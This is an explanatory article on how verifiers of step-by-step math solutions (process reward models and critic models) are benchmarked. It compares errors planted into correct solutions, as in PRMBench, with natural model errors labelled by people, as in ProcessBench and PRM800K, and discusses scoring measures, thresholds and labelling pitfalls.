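# Testing mathematical verifiers on planted errors and on natural errors

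## What is a verifier asked to do, and how is it scored?

Language models solve mathematics problems by writing a series of steps, each a line or a short paragraph, that ends with an answer. The steps often contain mistakes. A verifier is a model that reads such a solution and judges whether its steps are correct. Developers use verifiers to choose the best of several candidate solutions and to reward good steps while training the generator, the model that wrote the solution. A verifier that misses errors or rejects correct steps is bad for both purposes, so researchers have built benchmarks that measure how well verifiers find errors.

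Most verifiers are either process reward models or critic models. A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to give each step in a solution a correctness score, usually between 0 and 1, with no explanation. A critic model is a general language model prompted to check a solution and report errors in words.

The meaning of a PRM's score depends on how its training data was labeled. In some datasets, people marked each step by hand. In others, a program cut the solution off after a given step and had a model write several continuations. The share of continuations that reached the right final answer became the step's label, called a Monte Carlo label. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, object that this label measures how useful a step was rather than whether it was correct. The two can differ because a model sometimes recovers from a false step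 and sometimes makes a mistake after a correct one.

Researchers get the flawed solutions they need to test a verifier in two ways. The first is to plant errors in correct solutions, as *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) did by having GPT-4o rewrite them. The second is to collect solutions that models wrote while trying to solve the problem, and have people look for the mistakes, which are called natural errors. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used this method. Planted errors are easier to label because whoever inserted them knows where they are, but natural errors are the kind that occur when a verifier is in use. How far success on planted errors predicts success on natural errors is an open question.

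Either way, the tester has to know where the error is, and checking the final answer is a poor substitute. In the hardest part of ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' experts found a wrong step in 51.8% of the solutions they read that had a correct final answer. A wrong final answer does prove that the solution contains an error, but a tester who checks only the answer wouldn't notice if a verifier rejected the solution by objecting to a correct step. This happens often. When Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5 judge every step of their solutions, it objected to something in about 94% of the flawed ones, but its first objection was in the right place in only about 68% (calculated from their summary scores).

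### One problem, from input to verdict

An item from ProcessBench shows what the task looks like. The problem is to find the integer $n$ with $0 \le n \le 180$ and $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The generator was Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and its solution runs as follows, with the steps numbered from 0 as in the benchmark:

- Step 0: cosine has a period of 360°, so $\cos(\theta + 360^\circ k) = \cos\theta$ for any integer $k$.
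- Step 1: $568 - 360 = 208$, so $\cos 568^\circ = \cos 208^\circ$.
- Step 2: cosine is symmetric about 180°, so $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, and therefore $\cos 208^\circ = \cos(-28^\circ)$.
- Step 3: cosine is an even function, so $\cos(-28^\circ) = \cos 28^\circ$.

From there the solution arrives at $n = 28$. The identity in step 2 is missing a minus sign and should be $\cos(180^\circ - \theta) = -\cos\theta$. This makes the answer wrong, since $\cos 208^\circ$ is about −0.88 and $\cos 28^\circ$ is about +0.88. The generator could have used $\cos\theta = \cos(360^\circ - \theta)$, which gives $\cos 208^\circ = \cos 152^\circ$ and the right answer, 152.

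The verifier receives the problem and the numbered steps, but not the correct answer. It must return the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. For this item, only 2 earns credit. A verifier that returns 3 gets the same score as one that returns −1, even though it detected a problem near the end.

Zheng and colleagues print one critic model's full response to this item. The model, QwQ-32B-Preview, accepts steps 0 and 1 after redoing the subtraction. At step 2 it considers what "symmetric about 180°" could mean, goes through a few identities, and then tests $\theta = 30^\circ$. The claimed identity would make $\cos 150^\circ$ equal to $\cos 30^\circ$, but the two have opposite signs. The model writes down the correct identity and returns 2. This is about as good as a verifier's response can be, because it identifies the right step for the right reason and gives a counterexample.

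### Why only the first error?

Step 3 is valid taken by itself, because cosine is an even function and so $\cos(-28^\circ) = \cos 28^\circ$. But it also carries the solution further towards a wrong answer, because it works on a quantity that should never have appeared. This leaves open whether the step should count as correct.

People disagree about whether a step is wrong if it reasons validly from an earlier mistake, and the disagreement is more about conventions than mathematics. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that computes $x = 2$ where it should have $x = 3$ and then does valid algebra with the wrong value. They consider the correctness of the later steps hard to determine, so their annotators mark only the earliest error. To be able to label every step, Pandit and colleagues adopt a strict rule that any step that rests on an earlier mistake is wrong, even if its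 own logic is sound. In an example from their instructions to annotators, a solution claims $1 + 1 = 3$ and then adds 5 to get 8, and both steps count as wrong. Under this rule, step 3 of the cosine solution is also wrong.

The *first* error is the same whichever convention is used, because no earlier mistake can affect it. This is a good reason to build a test around it. But a first-error label doesn't record later, independent mistakes, and a verifier gets no credit for finding them.

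What makes a step wrong is still open to argument. The ProcessBench guidelines count false calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts, and the omission of a condition or justification that the solution needs as errors. Pandit and colleagues, whose problems mostly call for proofs, treat a step as wrong if it invokes a theorem without meeting its assumptions, even if the conclusion is true.

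### From scores to a step index

A critic model can simply write "2". A PRM cannot, because it only produces numbers. In the version that Pisano and Navigli built, a program inserts a marker into the text after each step, and a small network on top of the language model turns the model's internal state at each marker into one score. Something then has to convert the list of scores into an index, and that something is a threshold $\tau$. Steps that score below $\tau$ count as wrong, and the verdict is the earliest of them:

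$$\hat{\imath} = \min\{\, i : r_i < \tau \,\}, \qquad \hat{\imath} = -1 \text{ if no step scores below } \tau,$$

where $r_i$ is the score of step $i$.

Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the cosine solution scores of 0.96, 0.91, 0.34 and 0.62 (these numbers are invented). The same PRM can then give different verdicts depending on the threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, the verdict is 2, which is right. With $\tau = 0.3$, every step passes and the verdict is −1. With $\tau = 0.95$, the verdict is 1, because the subtraction in step 1, though correct, is the first step to score below the threshold.

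The choice of threshold matters, and researchers make it differently. For the PRMs in their study that produce graded scores, Zheng and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on GSM8K, the part of ProcessBench with grade-school word problems, and kept it for the harder parts. For one of these PRMs, Skywork-PRM-7B, they also report results with a threshold chosen separately for each part. On the olympiad problems of OlympiadBench, this raised the share of fully correct solutions that it passed from 31.9% to 48.1%. The share of flawed solutions in which it named the right step also rose slightly, from 17.9% to 18.9%, probably because an over-strict threshold causes mistakes on flawed solutions too. If a sound early step scores below the threshold, the verifier names that step instead of the real error.

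Pandit and colleagues instead tuned each PRM's threshold on 100 randomly chosen solutions from their own benchmark, trying values from 0.1 to 0.9. They note that performance can vary considerably with the threshold. A published score therefore reflects both the PRM and its threshold, so it is worth checking how the threshold was chosen.

Critic models have no threshold, but the wording of the prompt plays a similar role. Pandit and colleagues tested critics on the first-error task in two ways. They either asked directly for the index of the first wrong step, or asked for a yes or no on every step and took the first "no". On their combined score (0 to 100), Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 with the direct question to 62.8 with the step-by-step one, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Neither form is better for every critic, and differences of ten points between critics may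 be partly due to the prompt.

### The measures

Two rates underlie nearly all of the scoring. The catch rate is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the correct first wrong step. The acceptance rate is the share of fully correct solutions that it passes without objection:

$$C = \frac{\text{flawed solutions where the verdict equals the true index}}{\text{all flawed solutions}}, \qquad A = \frac{\text{correct solutions where the verdict is } -1}{\text{all correct solutions}}.$$

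Neither is worth much alone. A program that always returns −1 has a perfect acceptance rate, and a trigger-happy verifier can have a decent catch rate while rejecting almost every correct solution it sees. ProcessBench F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, and balanced accuracy as their ordinary average:

$$F_1 = \frac{2CA}{C + A}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{C + A}{2}.$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two rates, so the program that always returns −1 gets an F1 of 0, even though its balanced accuracy is 50.

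Pandit and colleagues call the acceptance rate the true positive rate and the catch rate the true negative rate, so "positive" means a correct solution. They call ProcessBench F1 "Balanced F1", which helps distinguish it from the standard F1 in statistics, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that deserved a flag) and recall (the share of items deserving a flag that got one).

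On the first-error task of Hard2Verify, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has a balanced accuracy of 49.44 and an F1 of 2.50. The F1 looks much worse, but both scores are computed from the same two rates, and together they determine those rates. The sum of the rates is twice the balanced accuracy, or 98.88. Their product is the F1 times that sum, divided by 2, or 123.6. The rates are therefore about 97.6 and 1.3.

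The formulas treat $C$ and $A$ symmetrically, so they don't determine which value is which. The detailed results show that the acceptance rate is 97.62% and the catch rate is 1.27%. On a benchmark of 200 solutions, these percentages correspond to passing 41 of 42 correct solutions and finding 2 of 158 errors.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has a low catch rate because it accepts most flawed solutions, not because it objects often but in the wrong place. When it had to give a verdict on every step, it objected to at least one step in only 16.5% of the flawed solutions, and it passed about 90% of the steps that annotators had marked wrong.

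The opposite failure also occurs, and F1 does not distinguish between the two. The table shows the Llama result alongside those of three critic models on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which consists of competition problems. The balanced accuracies in the ProcessBench rows are simple averages of the two published rates.

| Critic model | Test | Catch rate | Acceptance rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
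|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Hard2Verify, first error | 1.3 | 97.6 | 2.5 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | ProcessBench, MATH | 3.4 | 98.3 | 6.5 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ProcessBench, MATH | 41.9 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 22.3 |
| o1-mini | ProcessBench, MATH | 83.5 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 89.3 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have almost the same F1 but behave very differently. The Qwen model almost never reports an error. The Llama model reports one in nearly every solution, correct or not, and identifies the right step in a fair number of the flawed ones. The two rates are therefore more informative than the F1 about how a verifier behaves.

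Pandit and colleagues use 50 as the score for random guessing, reasoning that a guesser would get 50% on both rates. That baseline is fair for a yes-or-no judgement but too high when the task is to find a step. Their solutions average a little over nine steps, so a program that picked at random among all the possible answers, including −1, would get roughly 10% on each rate and an F1 of about 10. The PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B gets an F1 of 37 on this task, which is weak but well above chance.

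PRMBench, the planted-error benchmark, has a measure of its own called PRMScore. It looks at every step and not only at the first error. One computes the textbook F1 twice, once for how well the verifier picks out the wrong steps and once for how well it picks out the correct ones, and averages the results:

$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_1^{\text{wrong}} + F_1^{\text{correct}}\right).$$

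Song and colleagues started from the F1 for wrong steps because they cared about finding errors. They added the F1 for correct steps because a verifier's bias towards one verdict could distort the first figure. Pisano and Navigli give Skywork-PRM-7B, for example, 89.2 on correct steps but only 40.9 on wrong ones, which average to a PRMScore of 65.1. Most of that score comes from recognising correct steps, which is easy because most steps are correct.

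This makes planted-error and natural-error results hard to compare. A PRMBench solution has 13.4 steps on average, of which 2.1 are wrong. The program that never objects to anything has an F1 of 0 for wrong steps. But it passes every correct step, and about 84% of the steps it passes are correct, so its F1 for correct steps is about 91. Its PRMScore is therefore around 46, while its ProcessBench F1 would be 0. Math-Shepherd-7B, an early PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, scores 47.0 on PRMBench, about one point above that program, and averages 31.5 on ProcessBench, 31.5 points above it. Its higher score on PRMBench is therefore not evidence that it does better on planted errors.

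PRMScore also depends on the proportion of wrong steps in the test, because precision does. The catch rate is computed only on flawed solutions and the acceptance rate only on correct ones, so changing the mix of the two doesn't affect either rate or the F1 computed from them. For these reasons, a raw PRMScore and a raw ProcessBench F1 should never be subtracted from each other. Comparing how the two measures rank a set of verifiers is safer, though differences between the measures can still affect the ranking.

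### The right step for the wrong reason

All of these measures score only the error location a verifier reports, not its explanation. For example, a critic that returns 2 for the cosine solution earns full credit even if it justifies that answer with the false claim that an angle of −28° is impossible.

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which a critic picked out the same step as the human annotators but misunderstood the problem or missed the actual mistake. These cases came up during the development of SCRIT (Self-evolving CRITic), a method for training critics on critiques they generate themselves. In a problem about counting handshakes, the critic misunderstood the graph theory involved, and its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. In another, about a finite geometric series, the critic missed the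 actual mistake in the calculation and ended on a wrong value.

To fix this, they changed the scoring rule. A critic gets credit only if it identifies the wrong step and supplies a correction that leads to a valid solution. For the cosine problem, it must return 2 and then get to 152.

Tang and colleagues also loosened the rule by accepting a verdict one step before or after the annotators' choice. They argue that many errors spread over neighbouring steps. In their example, a solution to a remainder problem misidentifies a pattern in one step and applies it in the next, so either step could fairly be called the error.

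Scores on hard problems are much lower under the revised rule, even though it is more tolerant. Zheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini under the original rule and reported an F1 of 93.2 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and 82.4 on Omni-MATH, the olympiad-level part. Under the revised rule, Tang and colleagues report 88.0 and 38.6. The comparison is rough because the runs were separate and used different prompts, but prompting probably doesn't explain a drop of more than 40 points on Omni-MATH.

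The fall should not be attributed entirely to lucky guesses, though, because the stricter rule also penalises critics that recognise an error but can't solve the problem. On an olympiad problem, a critic may see clearly that a lemma is false without being able to finish the proof. Conversely, a strong critic could object to step 2 for a silly reason, solve the problem from scratch, and still satisfy the rule. The correction directly shows that the critic can solve the problem, which is good but indirect evidence that it understood the error.

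The rule also cannot extend to PRMs, because they produce scores and no text. Pisano and Navigli had this problem with MR-Ben, a benchmark that in its full form requires a verifier to locate the error, explain it and correct it. They had to drop everything except the location. Any comparison that includes both PRMs and critics can likewise use only the step index.

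## How are errors planted in correct solutions?

To plant an error, a tester chooses a step in a correct solution and a kind of error, then rewrites the step and decides whether to change the later steps to match. The tester then filters out failed edits and may have people check a sample of the rest. A program can make the edit by a simple rule, such as changing a digit. PRMBench and similar benchmarks instead use a language model, because it can also plant reasoning errors.

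The main attraction is the cheap label. Suppose the original steps are $s_0, \dots, s_n$ and the tester replaces $s_j$ with $\tilde{s}_j$. The label "first error at $j$" is right if two conditions hold:

$$s_0, \dots, s_{j-1} \text{ are all correct}, \qquad \tilde{s}_j \text{ is wrong}.$$

Nothing after step $j$ can affect the label, but either condition can fail.

### Choosing the solution and the step

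Whether the steps before a planted error are correct depends on the source solution. Song and colleagues built PRMBench from PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels for individual steps of model-written solutions to competition problems. They selected solutions labeled completely correct and removed low-quality ones.

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, used the same dataset, PRM800K, to test language models as judges of reasoning. Each step in PRM800K is labelled +1 if it is correct and advances the solution, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is incorrect. Mittal and Arike kept only solutions with at least five steps, all labelled +1, which left 450 solutions with a median of 13 steps.

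Solutions can also be checked for correctness without human labels. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, trained a version of Qwen2.5-72B to write solutions in which a tag on each step names the kind of reasoning, such as breaking the problem into parts or drawing a deduction. They kept solutions whose final answer matched the reference answer and whose steps all passed a check by GPT-4o. This is cheaper than human labeling, but the solutions are less certain to be correct. ProcessBench showed that a matching answer is weak evidence of correct steps on hard problems, so the method relies mostly on GPT-4o's check. If GPT-4o missed a mistake that comes before the planted error, the label still points to the planted error, and a verifier that finds the real first error gets no credit.

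Mittal and Arike placed the error at a random step between 30% and 90% of the way through the solution, so a judge can't do well by inspecting only the first and last steps. In PRMBench, Song and colleagues let GPT-4o choose the position, which varies with the type of error. The first wrong step is step 7.8 on average, but 4.9 for circular reasoning and 11.4 for overconfident claims. Position depends more strongly on the type of error in SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH, where solutions average 8.7 steps. Errors in restating the problem begin at step 1.5 on average, and errors in combining conclusions begin at step 7.2.

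A model that chooses where to plant errors may also select some kinds of passage more often than others. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in research papers to test automated reviewers, and compared the passages their model altered with those it could have altered. The model altered 22% of the equations in the shortest quarter and 44% of those in the longest.

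### Choosing the kind of error

To make a PRMBench item, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o a problem, its answer, a correct solution and a description of one type of error. GPT-4o could change steps, add steps or change the problem itself. It returned the altered solution with a list of the steps it had changed, a list of the steps that were now wrong, and an explanation. The labels came from GPT-4o's own list of wrong steps. In C2-Faith, by contrast, a program sets the error's position before the model writes anything.

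PRMBench has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels, in nine categories:

| Category | What the item contains | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Steps that the solution does not need | 758 |
| Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | 758 |
| Empirical soundness | A claim that contradicts established facts | 757 |
| Step consistency | A step that conflicts with another step | 758 |
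| Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 757 |
| Confidence invariance | A false claim made with unwarranted certainty | 757 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or assumption | 756 |
| Deception resistance | A false statement altered subtly enough to look true | 750 |
| Multi-solution consistency | A correct alternative solution, with no planted error | 165 |

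Some planted errors are not mathematical errors. In Song and colleagues' example of redundancy, the problem gives the price of a gelato as 1,200 lire or \$1.50 and asks what 1,000,000 lire are worth. The original solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 to get 0.00125, then multiplies by 1,000,000 to get \$1,250. GPT-4o added two lines, one repeating the division and the other the multiplication. These lines count as wrong steps, even though both are true and the final answer is still right.

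A verifier that judges correctness should accept these steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B mostly does. It flags 5.4% of the steps labeled wrong in this category, compared with 50.6% in empirical soundness. It is less clear whether a verifier should accept circular reasoning. In the published example, the altered solution assumes that an expression equals 2 and then confirms it. None of its lines is false, but they don't prove that the expression equals 2. The two categories make up about a quarter of the benchmark.

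The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview generated PRMBench's multi-solution items, and Song and colleagues kept the correct ones. These are the only fully correct solutions in the benchmark and make up less than 3% of it, so PRMBench provides little evidence of how often a verifier accepts correct solutions.

The remaining categories do contain errors, but of very different kinds. For empirical soundness, GPT-4o changed the lire solution to include a 10% transaction fee that the problem never mentions, which gives \$1,375. For prerequisite sensitivity, it changed the equation in the problem from $|x - 3| = 5$ to $(\sqrt{x-3})^2 = 5$. The solution still gives $x = 8$ and $x = -2$, although the square root now rules out −2.

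The example for deception resistance is much closer to a mistake a student might make. It concerns the mean value theorem, which guarantees a point where a function's derivative equals its average rate of change. The problem asks for a proof that a function with three components has one such point shared by all three. This is false, and the original solution gives a counterexample. The altered solution applies the theorem as if a single point must work for every component, and wrongly concludes that the claim is true.

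Mittal and Arike's prompt suggested four ways to break a step: reverse a comparison or an operation, swap quantities, add an unwarranted assumption, or apply the wrong rule. They used no fixed categories. Most edits are tiny. In 247 of the 450 cases, the old and new steps have more than 90% character similarity and differ in a number or an operator, as when "add 19x" becomes "subtract 19x".

### Deciding what happens to the later steps

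The cosine problem shows why the later steps matter. The table starts from a repaired version of the solution, in which step 2 uses $\cos\theta = \cos(360^\circ - \theta)$. The planted error is a subtraction mistake that gives 218 instead of 208.

| Step | Correct solution | Only step 1 changed | Later steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine has a period of 360° | Cosine has a period of 360° | Cosine has a period of 360° |
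| 1 | $568 - 360 = 208$, so $\cos 568^\circ = \cos 208^\circ$ | $568 - 360 = 218$, so $\cos 568^\circ = \cos 218^\circ$ | $568 - 360 = 218$, so $\cos 568^\circ = \cos 218^\circ$ |
| 2 | $\cos 208^\circ = \cos 152^\circ$ | $\cos 208^\circ = \cos 152^\circ$ | $\cos 218^\circ = \cos 142^\circ$ |
| 3 | 152 is between 0 and 180, so $n = 152$ | 152 is between 0 and 180, so $n = 152$ | 142 is between 0 and 180, so $n = 142$ |

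If only step 1 changes, a verifier can detect the error by redoing the subtraction or by comparing the 218 at the end of step 1 with the 208 at the start of step 2. The comparison takes no arithmetic, but it doesn't reveal which step is wrong, so a verifier that relies on it may return 2 and get no credit. Solving the problem independently doesn't help, because the final answer is still 152.

If the later steps are recomputed, the mismatch disappears because every step after the first error follows from the one before. To find the error, the verifier has to either redo the subtraction or solve the problem itself, notice that 142 is not 152, and work backwards. A solution altered this way is more like the natural one, in which the generator reasoned correctly from its own false value.

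The first-error label is 1 in both versions, but labelling every step is harder. When only step 1 changes, step 2 is a true statement that doesn't follow from step 1. Step 2 is also true when the later steps are recomputed, since $\cos 218^\circ = \cos 142^\circ$, but it builds on the earlier mistake, so its label depends on the labelling convention. Such steps have to be labelled in PRMBench because its score covers every step.

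Mittal and Arike altered one step and left the others unchanged, so a mismatch with later steps can give the error away if the judge has those steps. In one of their tests, the judge gets only the altered step and the steps before it. In another, it gets the whole solution and must find the bad step.

In Song and colleagues' published examples, GPT-4o usually carried the error forward. One solution uses $x^2 = x - 1$ where it should use $x^2 = x + 1$, and its final answer changes from 2 to 0. Solutions in SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH also have 3.0 wrong steps on average. GPT-4o can avoid carrying the error forward by planting it after the work is finished. In the example of an overconfident claim, the solution reaches \$1,250 and then adds a line that "corrects" this to \$12,500. If GPT-4o did this often, that would explain why the first error in this category comes so late.

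### Filtering and checking by hand

Language models don't always follow instructions, so some planted errors are unusable. For PRMBench, Song and colleagues discarded output that broke their formatting rules. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or equivalent qualifications then checked 10% of the items, or about 620. They judged over 92% of the altered solutions to be plausible attempts that were wrong in the intended way, and over 98% to be really different from the originals.

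This is more reassuring about the solutions than about the labels, because the volunteers were not instructed to confirm GPT-4o's list of wrong steps. The 92% is therefore not an accuracy rate for the 83,456 step labels. The check also covered only a tenth of the benchmark. If up to 8% of the unchecked items have the same faults, up to about 450 bad items remain.

Li and colleagues filtered every item instead. After removing badly formatted output, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether each solution looked plausible, contained an error, and had an error of the intended type. It accepted 92.7%, which left 2,995 items. Three volunteers applied the same criteria to a random 10% and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time on average. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two judges who each accepted 92.7% of items at random would agree about 86% of the time.

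MathCheck-GSM (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller benchmark of the same general kind. Song and colleagues list it as having 516 cases, step-level evaluation, a single class of error and synthetic annotation, whereas they list PRMBench's annotation as both synthetic and human. Mittal and Arike likewise report no human check of their rewritten steps.

The most elaborate filter comes from Nguyen and colleagues' work on research papers. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether each altered passage was well formed, whether the paper contained evidence to judge it against, whether the edit contradicted that evidence, and whether the change was merely cosmetic. Renaming the index of a sum from $i$ to $j$, for example, would be rejected as cosmetic because the formula's meaning stays the same. After this and other automatic checks, 3,365 errors remained in 74 papers.

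### How the labels fail

An edit may leave the step it changes correct. Suppose a model tries to spoil step 0 of the cosine solution by changing the period from 360° to 720°. The new step states that $\cos(\theta + 720^\circ k) = \cos\theta$ for any integer $k$, which is true, but the label is 0. Step 1, which subtracts 360, now lacks a stated justification. A careful verifier could reasonably return 1 or −1, and neither would earn credit.

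Other edits are not clearly errors. For example, a model might delete the remark in step 3 that 152 lies between 0 and 180. Under the ProcessBench guidelines this could count as an error, but many readers would accept the step because the condition is easy to check.

Similar problems appear in the examples that Song and colleagues print. One asks for the value of

$$\left(1 + \cos\tfrac{\pi}{8}\right)\left(1 + \cos\tfrac{3\pi}{8}\right)\left(1 + \cos\tfrac{5\pi}{8}\right)\left(1 + \cos\tfrac{7\pi}{8}\right).$$

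The solution correctly reduces this to a product of squared sines. The planted part then uses the formula for a *sum* of sines, which is no use here. The labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but several of these steps are true. Step 9 gives the correct formula, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false statement is in step 12, which replaces $\sin\frac{\pi}{4}$ with 1. Step 14 is a remark that this approach doesn't help, and step 15 gives the right answer, 1/8.

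The label on step 8 is defensible if a pointless plan counts as an error, but the label on step 15 is harder to defend. A verifier that flagged only the false arithmetic would miss the labelled first error and lose marks for accepting true steps.

A rewrite can also introduce a second, unintended mistake. In the example for domain consistency, GPT-4o planted the false rule $x^3 = \sqrt[3]{x}$ and obtained $\sqrt[3]{x} - 2x + 1$. The next step simplifies this to $\sqrt[3]{x} - x + 1$, which is a new algebra error. GPT-4o's explanation mentions only the planted error and its consequences. The second mistake doesn't affect a first-error label, but it would matter in a study of how verifiers respond to one particular type of error.

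A correctly labeled step can still be an unfair test. The step with the wrong substitution for $x^2$ begins with "Incorrectly substitute", so a verifier could catch the error without doing any algebra. These few examples don't show how common such faults are in the full benchmark.

Mittal and Arike offer indirect evidence that most of their labels are right. They showed GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini each altered step with the steps before it, and asked whether it followed. All three marked the step as invalid in 79.8% of cases. o4-mini rejected only 10.4% of the original steps, so the share rejected by all three can't be higher than that. The gap is far too large to come from harmless edits, so most of the edits must have made the step wrong. The other fifth may contain subtle errors or none, and a human reader would have to check which.

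The original solutions may also contain errors. When the judges read whole solutions with no planted error, GPT-4.1 reported an error in 54.9% of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 49.3% and o4-mini in 40.4%. If some of these reports are right, those solutions already contained an error, and an error planted in them may not be the first. But people had approved every step, so most of the reports are probably false alarms. Some may have resulted from the setup. As Mittal and Arike describe it, the judges received the steps without the problem, and a step that uses information from the problem can then look unsupported.

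Nguyen and colleagues went further and checked validity directly. One of them read 40 planted errors that had survived every filter, ten of each main type, along with the original passage and the model's explanation, and judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. Most of the problems had two causes. In some numerical edits, the program had marked only part of a number for replacement, so $5 \times 10^{-6}$ became the malformed $5 \times 10^{-12}10^{-6}$. In some edits to empirical claims, nothing in the paper clearly contradicted the new claim, so it was unsupported but not demonstrably false.

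The valid share is 82.5%, and with only 40 cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. This is lower than the 92% for PRMBench, but Song and colleagues' volunteers had no "ambiguous" option, and counting the ambiguous cases as valid would raise the figure for papers to 95%. Solutions to maths problems should also be easier to label than papers, because they are short and a reader can usually check a step by working it out. A similar audit of PRMBench or C2-Faith, in which people checked both that each error exists and where it is, would be more informative than either percentage.

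## How are first errors labelled in solutions that models really wrote?

To label a natural error, someone who knows enough mathematics to follow the solution has to read it from the start and decide which step is the first wrong one. Careful readers often disagree about which step that is.

Early on, researchers collected such labels to train verifiers rather than to test them. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave annotators a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a "major mistake". A step counted if it stated something incorrect, or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it. They collected duplicate labels for a fifth of the solutions and used them to identify the annotators who agreed least with the others. They removed those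 annotators' work and the problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous, which together made up about 20% of the data.

### PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected labels on a much larger scale, for solutions to the competition problems in MATH. All the solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that they had fine-tuned to write one step per line. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, recorded as +1, 0 and −1 in the published dataset.

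Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two ways. In the main text, it marks ambiguous steps, such as those that are subtly misleading or technically valid but poor suggestions. In their summary of the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress, and every other step is negative. Under these instructions, a negative step need not be false. For example, a line that states a true result but skips the long calculation behind it could be negative because a reader can't easily verify it. Anyone who uses PRM800K as a record of mathematical errors may therefore count some correct steps as errors.

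The collection had two phases. In phase 1, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point in a solution. If every alternative was negative, they could write a step themselves. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positive ones. This was cumbersome. The alternatives were repetitive, and many solutions contained reasonable remarks but made no progress. Phase 1 produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total. In phase 2, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers read each one and stopped at the first negative step.

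Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at the first error. The first is that it simplifies the comparison between a PRM and a model trained only on whether whole solutions were correct. Both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, and for a flawed one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Labels on later steps would have given the PRM a further advantage. The second reason is that marking the first error takes little extra work, because without an answer to check, a person can only establish that a solution is flawed by finding a mistake in it.

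Lightman and colleagues selected the phase 2 solutions over ten rounds, rather than at random. In each round they generated many solutions per problem, scored them with their best PRM so far, and sent labellers the highest-scoring solutions among those with a wrong final answer. Then they retrained the PRM on the new labels. They reasoned that the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these solutions, so the labels would be useful for training. As a result, only 13.2% of phase 2 solutions end correctly, compared with 85.1% in phase 1.

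PRM800K contains natural errors, but it over-represents those that a particular PRM missed in 2023. It also has few solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, because phase 2 selected solutions with wrong answers. A solution with a right answer got in only if someone added it by hand or the automatic grader made a mistake.

Before phase 2, labellers had to pass a screening test of 30 questions. Researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong, and labellers needed to agree with them at least 75% of the time. Lightman and colleagues then mixed further test questions into the work and removed labellers whose work got worse. The labellers saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but no reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

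PRM800K has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions, but it is a poor test of error location. Flawed solutions from phase 2 end at their first error, so a verifier could locate the error in each by always naming the last step. When Zheng and colleagues compared existing test sets with ProcessBench, they counted only 90 solutions from PRM800K, the complete ones in its phase 1 test set.

### ProcessBench

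Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench as a test from the start. They had twelve open Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, solve problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For the two olympiad-level sets, they dropped models with low accuracy, leaving eight. A bug also kept Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct out of the MATH part.

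Some models start a new paragraph for every line of algebra, while others put several deductions into one. To make the steps more uniform, Zheng and colleagues removed all line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones without changing the words. This reformatting altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed. The breaks affect scoring because a verifier has fewer places to choose from when the steps are long.

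They then selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, taking 200 of each from GSM8K and 500 of each from each of the other three sources.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an examination and a tutorial. Many still hesitated to label a solution when they weren't sure how to solve the problem, which made the work slower and less accurate. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions, but told them to check the model's own argument step by step.

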